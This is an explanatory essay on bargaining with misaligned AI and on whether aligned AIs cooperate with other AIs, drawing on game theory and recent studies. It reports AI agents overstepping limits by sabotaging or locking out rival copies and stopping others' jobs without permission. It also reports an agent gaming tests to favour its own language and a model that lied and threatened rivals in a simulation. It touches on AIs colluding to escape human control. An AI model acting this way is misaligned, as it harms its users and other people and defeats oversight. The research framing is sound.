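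Humans could check some of what the AI provided immediately, such as a report of a security flaw. For the rest, they could withhold most of the payment until better tools let them judge whether the AI had kept its word. The AI would then have a reason to want humans to stay in control, because a hostile successor might not pay.

The main difficulty is getting the AI to believe the developer's offer. An AI that admits to misalignment gives up its main leverage, and the developer could then retrain it without paying. Developers also routinely test AIs in fictional situations, so an AI has good reason to suspect that any offer is another test. Redwood Research suggests building a record of kept promises and using independent trustees, so that the AI relies more on the trustees than on the developer. Even then, a company cannot bind its government or future generations, which limits how much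 it can credibly promise to pay.

There has been little experimental work. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a test in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, in some cases with up to $4,000 going to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering a chance to take its objection to Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic. The test shows that an AI may respond to an offer, but it is weak evidence about how a scheming AI with a lot to hide would respond. Payment could even encourage scheming, because an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence against itself might misbehave to create evidence it could sell.

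Another approach is to agree on a division before anyone knows who will be strong. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of the United States and China, each with an even chance of gaining total dominance through AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country values every doubling of its resources equally, it would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an agreement to split everything evenly would give it 5,000.

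This large gain comes from aversion to risk. A party that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at about 5,000 units and gain almost nothing from the agreement. An AI with insatiable goals might value units this way, so the method may work better between governments than between humans and the AIs they have most reason to fear. The gain also shrinks as one side becomes clearly more likely to win.

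Once one side has clearly won, it has a strong reason to break the agreement, and the loser can no longer punish it. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow in step, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win by defecting once. Each would need to see what the other was building, but a decisive technology might be easy to hide. They could instead renegotiate every few decades, as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed after 30 years, but whoever had become stronger by then would demand better terms. AI systems that enforce the agreement automatically, or a jointly built force under AI control, might bind even the winner, if both sides could verify how they worked.

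Mohseni also recommends making binding commitments while humans can still halt development. But for those commitments to hold after humans lose that leverage, something other than humans has to enforce them. If another AI enforces them, the outcome depends on whether that AI cares about people. A constraint built into the powerful AI itself would be a form of alignment.

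## Would an AI aligned with humans cooperate reliably with other powerful AIs?

An aligned AI has goals that match what the humans it serves want. This definition doesn't settle how the AI treats everyone else, including other AIs it may have to deal with that serve other people or nobody.

### Serving one side

Suppose two companies each send an AI to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each company keeps the points its AI earns. Against a cooperator, an AI earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If a company cares only about its own points, then the more faithfully its AI serves it, the more reliably the AI defects. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning AIs with different people does not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge.

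This can happen even when the principal cares somewhat about the other side. Suppose the principal values each point the other side earns at w of its own points. Cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3w to the principal and defecting is worth 5, so the AI should cooperate only if w is at least 2/3. A perfectly aligned AI would therefore still defect on behalf of a company that cared half as much about a rival as about itself, though such a company would be unusually generous.

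A principal may also care about keeping its word, and an aligned AI would inherit that concern. But a company may sincerely want its AI to honour an agreement in the first round, then change its mind and tell the AI to break it in the last. If the AI always follows its principal's latest wishes, its promises are only as reliable as the principal's, and a partner has to trust both the AI and the principal.

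A developer could instead train the AI to keep agreements even when its principal tells it to break them. Principals might welcome this in advance, because partners would offer better terms to an AI they could trust. Such an AI would resemble Gauthier's constrained maximizer, except that the developer would supply the disposition to keep agreements. But nobody could easily stop the AI from carrying out an agreement it had misunderstood or should never have made.

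Some writers use "aligned" more broadly, for an AI that does what is good for everyone. Such an AI would by definition give weight to the other side's interests. But a company that pays for a negotiator will usually want one that takes its side.

### Ten rounds against two kinds of defector

Suppose an aligned AI wants to cooperate and plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table shows its total score, with its partner's in brackets.

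| Aligned AI's strategy | Partner always defects | Partner defects only in round ten |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | 0 (50) | 27 (32) |
| Tit for Tat | 9 (14) | 27 (32) |

Tit for Tat does much better than unconditional cooperation against a constant defector, because it loses only the first round. It does no better against a partner that waits until the tenth and last round to defect, because the game ends before it can retaliate.

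The aligned AI could protect itself by also defecting in round ten. Both would then score 28, so the aligned AI would gain only one point. But if the partner was going to cooperate, the aligned AI would have betrayed it. And if both sides expect a defection in round ten, they have less reason to cooperate in round nine.

With equal stakes in every round, a betrayal at the end does little damage. The aligned AI still scores 27, compared with 10 if both sides had defected throughout. If the payoffs in the last round are a hundred times larger, the aligned AI still scores 27, but its partner scores 527. Reciprocity limits the damage to one round, so it protects an agent well only if no single round matters too much. Two sides can sometimes keep the stakes of each round small by splitting a large exchange into many small ones, but not if one side is waiting for a chance to seize everything at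 once.

### When an AI has to cooperate

Unconditional cooperation also gives other players no reason to cooperate. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024; published in *npj Complexity*, 2026) showed this in simulations. Groups of five played a public goods game in which each member could contribute $1, and the pot was multiplied by a factor r before the players shared it equally. Over 10,000 generations, strategies that earned more spread through a population of 1,024 simulated players, while AI agents replaced some of each player's neighbours.

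If r is 3, a player who contributes $1 gets back only 60 cents of it, and so loses 40 cents whatever the other four members give. Accordingly, Hintze and Adami found that requiring the AI agents to cooperate had no effect on how often the players cooperated. Players still didn't contribute until r reached about 5.

When players could control the AI agents around them, they made the agents contribute and kept their own money. Players cooperated more only when the agents copied them. If a share ρ of a player's four neighbours are copying agents, contributing pays when

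r ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ).

If half the neighbours copy the player, a contribution of $1 brings in another $2, and the r above which contributing pays falls from 5 to about 1.7. If all of them copy the player, it falls to 1.

This is a strong argument for conditional cooperation, but the model makes copying easier than it would be in practice. The agents know exactly how likely the player is to cooperate, so they don't have to wait for a defection before responding. The player also doesn't pay for the agents' contributions, whereas someone would have to pay for those of real agents. The simulated players were strategies under selection, so the result doesn't show how people would react.

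People may respond differently from the simulated players, who used their control over AI agents to exploit them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment in which participants played a group game with a shared risk. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when participants delegated their moves to artificial agents, though the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Choosing an agent's behaviour in advance might make people more cooperative than choosing each move themselves.

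### An AI aligned with other people

The most promising partner for an aligned AI is another AI that faithfully serves a different principal. That principal probably wants many of the same things as the first AI's principal, such as a working market, and loses from a damaging fight. Both AIs can explain what their principals want and look for a deal. Hammond and colleagues think situations in which one side can gain only at the other's expense are fairly rare.

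*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIs arranging medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of a charity, two governments and a delivery company. All four parties want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down. Each AI could serve its principal perfectly and still delay the aid by holding out for better terms.

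Even identical goals don't guarantee coordination. Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 to follow the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another to follow an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but better models could have the same problem if they had incompatible habits and no time to talk.

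More recently, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. In each of the 77 scenarios, users wanted more of a shared resource than was available. In one group of scenarios, researchers shared a computing budget. In another, programmers needed to get their changes tested and merged before a release. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent had to take a slot from someone with a routine appointment and rebook that person.

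The table shows how well two of Anthropic's models did when the separate agents could message each other. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic row gives the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
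|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic appointments | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the remaining scenarios, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and a single shared agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Most of these failures don't look like deliberate defection. In the computing scenarios, many agents never did anything, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, the agent that completed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but often went ahead before receiving it. When the researchers blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they only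 reran them.

Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic agents simple instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. That was higher than the shared agent's rate without those instructions. Adding a team leader also helped in the computing scenarios. Better procedures would probably have helped less if the agents had mainly been trying to take advantage of one another.

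Some behaviour was closer to defection. In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did this about 0.6 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. But runs with such interference usually achieved more in total, perhaps because the agents had cut less important jobs. An agent that respects every other user's work can therefore still leave the group worse off.

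The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of divided loyalties, because the shared agent received every user's request, while each separate agent started with only its own user's. Some of the gap therefore comes from missing information. The difference in information is realistic, since people who send their own agents may not want to reveal everything, but we can't tell from the study how much of the gap would remain if the agents had the same information.

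Giving everyone the same agent has difficulties too. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar warn in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) that agents controlled by large technology companies would probably increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. They want each person to have an agent that acts only for that person. A shared agent also has to decide whose wishes matter more. Yang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) that developers have optimised most current systems for a single user whose instructions have sole authority. Whoever designs the shared agent then has to solve the bargaining problem between its users.

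### A misaligned AI

A misaligned AI can be a useful partner while it expects to gain from future exchanges, because it then has the same reason to cooperate as any other strategic agent. An aligned AI can trade with a misaligned one without trusting the other's goals, provided that contracts or retaliation make cheating unprofitable.

It can even make sense to trade with an AI that will certainly cheat in the end. Suppose the two cooperate for nine rounds, which earns the aligned AI 27 points, and the partner then inflicts a loss of L. The aligned AI ends up with 27 − L, compared with 10 if both had defected throughout, so trading is worthwhile if L is below 17. But if the partner could use the final round to disempower the people the aligned AI serves, L would be enormous, and no ordinary series of trades would make up for it. The trades could also give the misaligned AI the resources it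 needs to attack.

Caring about people can make an aligned AI vulnerable to threats. A misaligned AI could threaten to release private information about the aligned AI's principal or damage a system that people depend on. An AI that only wanted to minimise the immediate harm might give in, but this would encourage more threats. Hammond and colleagues note that commitments can be used to make threats or to resist them. A known policy of never giving in could deter a calculating opponent, but people would suffer if the opponent misjudged the policy and carried out its threat anyway.

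Developers therefore want AIs that others can't exploit and that also avoid unnecessary fights. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how hard it is to achieve both. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in a simulated competition between vending businesses. Anthropic blamed this training together with other training specific to business, and the behaviour disappeared when it left out both in a later model.

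AIs may cooperate with one another against their principals' wishes, so more cooperation is not always better. An aligned AI should refuse to help a misaligned one escape human control, however fair the terms. Reliable cooperation therefore requires judging which partners and projects deserve it.

### A copy of the same model

Two copies of one model have an unusual reason to cooperate, because each may expect the other to make the same choice. Suppose an AI thinks its copy will match its choice with probability p. It can expect 3p points if it cooperates and p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p, if it defects. Cooperating looks better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

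Hammond and colleagues describe this as evidential reasoning, because the AI treats its own choice as evidence about what its copy will do. Some philosophers reject it because the AI's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, and defecting earns more whatever the copy does. An AI that accepts this objection will defect against its copy even if it is certain that the copy will defect too. Two copies can therefore rely on this kind of cooperation only if both accept evidential reasoning.

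Copies also work for different people and see different information, so their choices may not match. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program. Each was told to use a different programming language, without the others knowing, so they couldn't all succeed. The researchers gave them four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

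The copies soon assumed that the others were deliberately getting in their way. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised malicious code as another copy's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one copy locking out the others or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

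This is encouraging, but in several runs the Mythos 5 agents reached a truce by agreeing to compare the three versions and keep the one that performed best. The losing agents then gave up on what their users had asked for. The copy using the programming language Rust also tried to choose tests that looked neutral but would favour Rust. The users might well have preferred a working program to an endless fight, so giving way may have been what an aligned agent should do, but they hadn't approved the compromise. In other successful runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to step in, which is safer when there is time.

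Similarity can also lead copies to the same bad choice. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic found that agents able to communicate adopted the same strategy and then all defected at the same time. In another experiment, agents competing for space in a job queue flooded it with automatic requests. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117. The agents behaved alike, as evidential reasoning requires, but they do not seem to have considered what would happen if every copy did the same.

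### Would more capable AIs find better bargains?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the usual way of building AI is badly suited to cooperation. Developers train a model on data that doesn't react to it and test it on fixed questions. After release, people, companies and other AIs change their behaviour in response to the model, so one that looked excellent in testing may do much worse.

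Trivedi and colleagues imagine three AI services competing to book restaurant tables in San Francisco in 2027. Each learns to make phantom bookings because this confirms as many seats as possible for its users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and other programs raise prices because demand appears to be high. Hundreds of people end up without dinner while tables stand empty. They conclude that alignment with each user is not enough, since every system has done what its designers asked.

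The program Downing made a simple version of this mistake in Axelrod's first tournament, when it began by assuming that its partners wouldn't respond to its moves. Trivedi and colleagues think greater capability can make the problem worse, because the more successfully an AI exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the more reason they have to change it.

Trivedi and colleagues argue against relying on a sufficiently capable AI to predict these reactions, because nobody has data on how the world will respond to a system that has never existed. People may also react to the prediction itself, and each AI has to predict what the others predict about it. Even a perfect prediction would not give an AI the right to impose an outcome on people who had no say in it. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want developers to test models against partners that adapt, and to design institutions along with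 the models.

The case for optimism is that capable, aligned AIs would try to avoid conflicts that leave their principals worse off than an available deal. If two AIs that understood their principals well were about to start such a conflict, a capable one would foresee the outcome. If it cared about its principal, it would look for a settlement, ask for a mediator or at least warn its principal. Repeated failures that every principal regrets would suggest that the AIs were less capable, or less aligned, than their developers thought. On this view, cooperation between aligned AIs is much like cooperation between people, and will improve as AIs become better aligned and more competent.

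AIs may even have some advantages over human negotiators. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AIs could search many more possible agreements, monitor whether each side keeps its word, and mediate human disputes. AIs that can inspect one another's code may be able to make promises that people can't.

This argument is convincing when the principals want nearly the same thing. Most of the failures in *Worse Together* involved inaction, missed messages or poor priorities, and better models should make fewer such mistakes. Mythos 5's truces are also evidence that more capable models need not be worse at cooperating, although Anthropic warns that its most capable models often locked out their rivals before making peace.

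The argument is weaker in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither AI can secure mutual cooperation alone. Each may understand that a deal would leave both principals better off and still serve its own principal best by defecting. Greater capability helps if it lets the AIs make an agreement that neither would gain by breaking. It could also help one of them hide a breach or win so decisively that the agreement no longer matters. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect failures between AIs with the same goal to become less common as AI improves, but think conflicts between AIs with different goals could get worse.

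Trivedi and colleagues show that individual alignment doesn't guarantee a good collective outcome, but their title's claim that cooperation is unlikely is harder to support. Developers can retrain models after seeing how others respond to them. Anderson expects developers to increasingly train models in groups, though this could create new problems if the training rewards winning. Cooperation rates also differ so much between current models that capability alone probably doesn't determine them. An AI that had trained with adaptive partners and could make binding agreements would be much more likely to cooperate than one that had only learned to please its own user.
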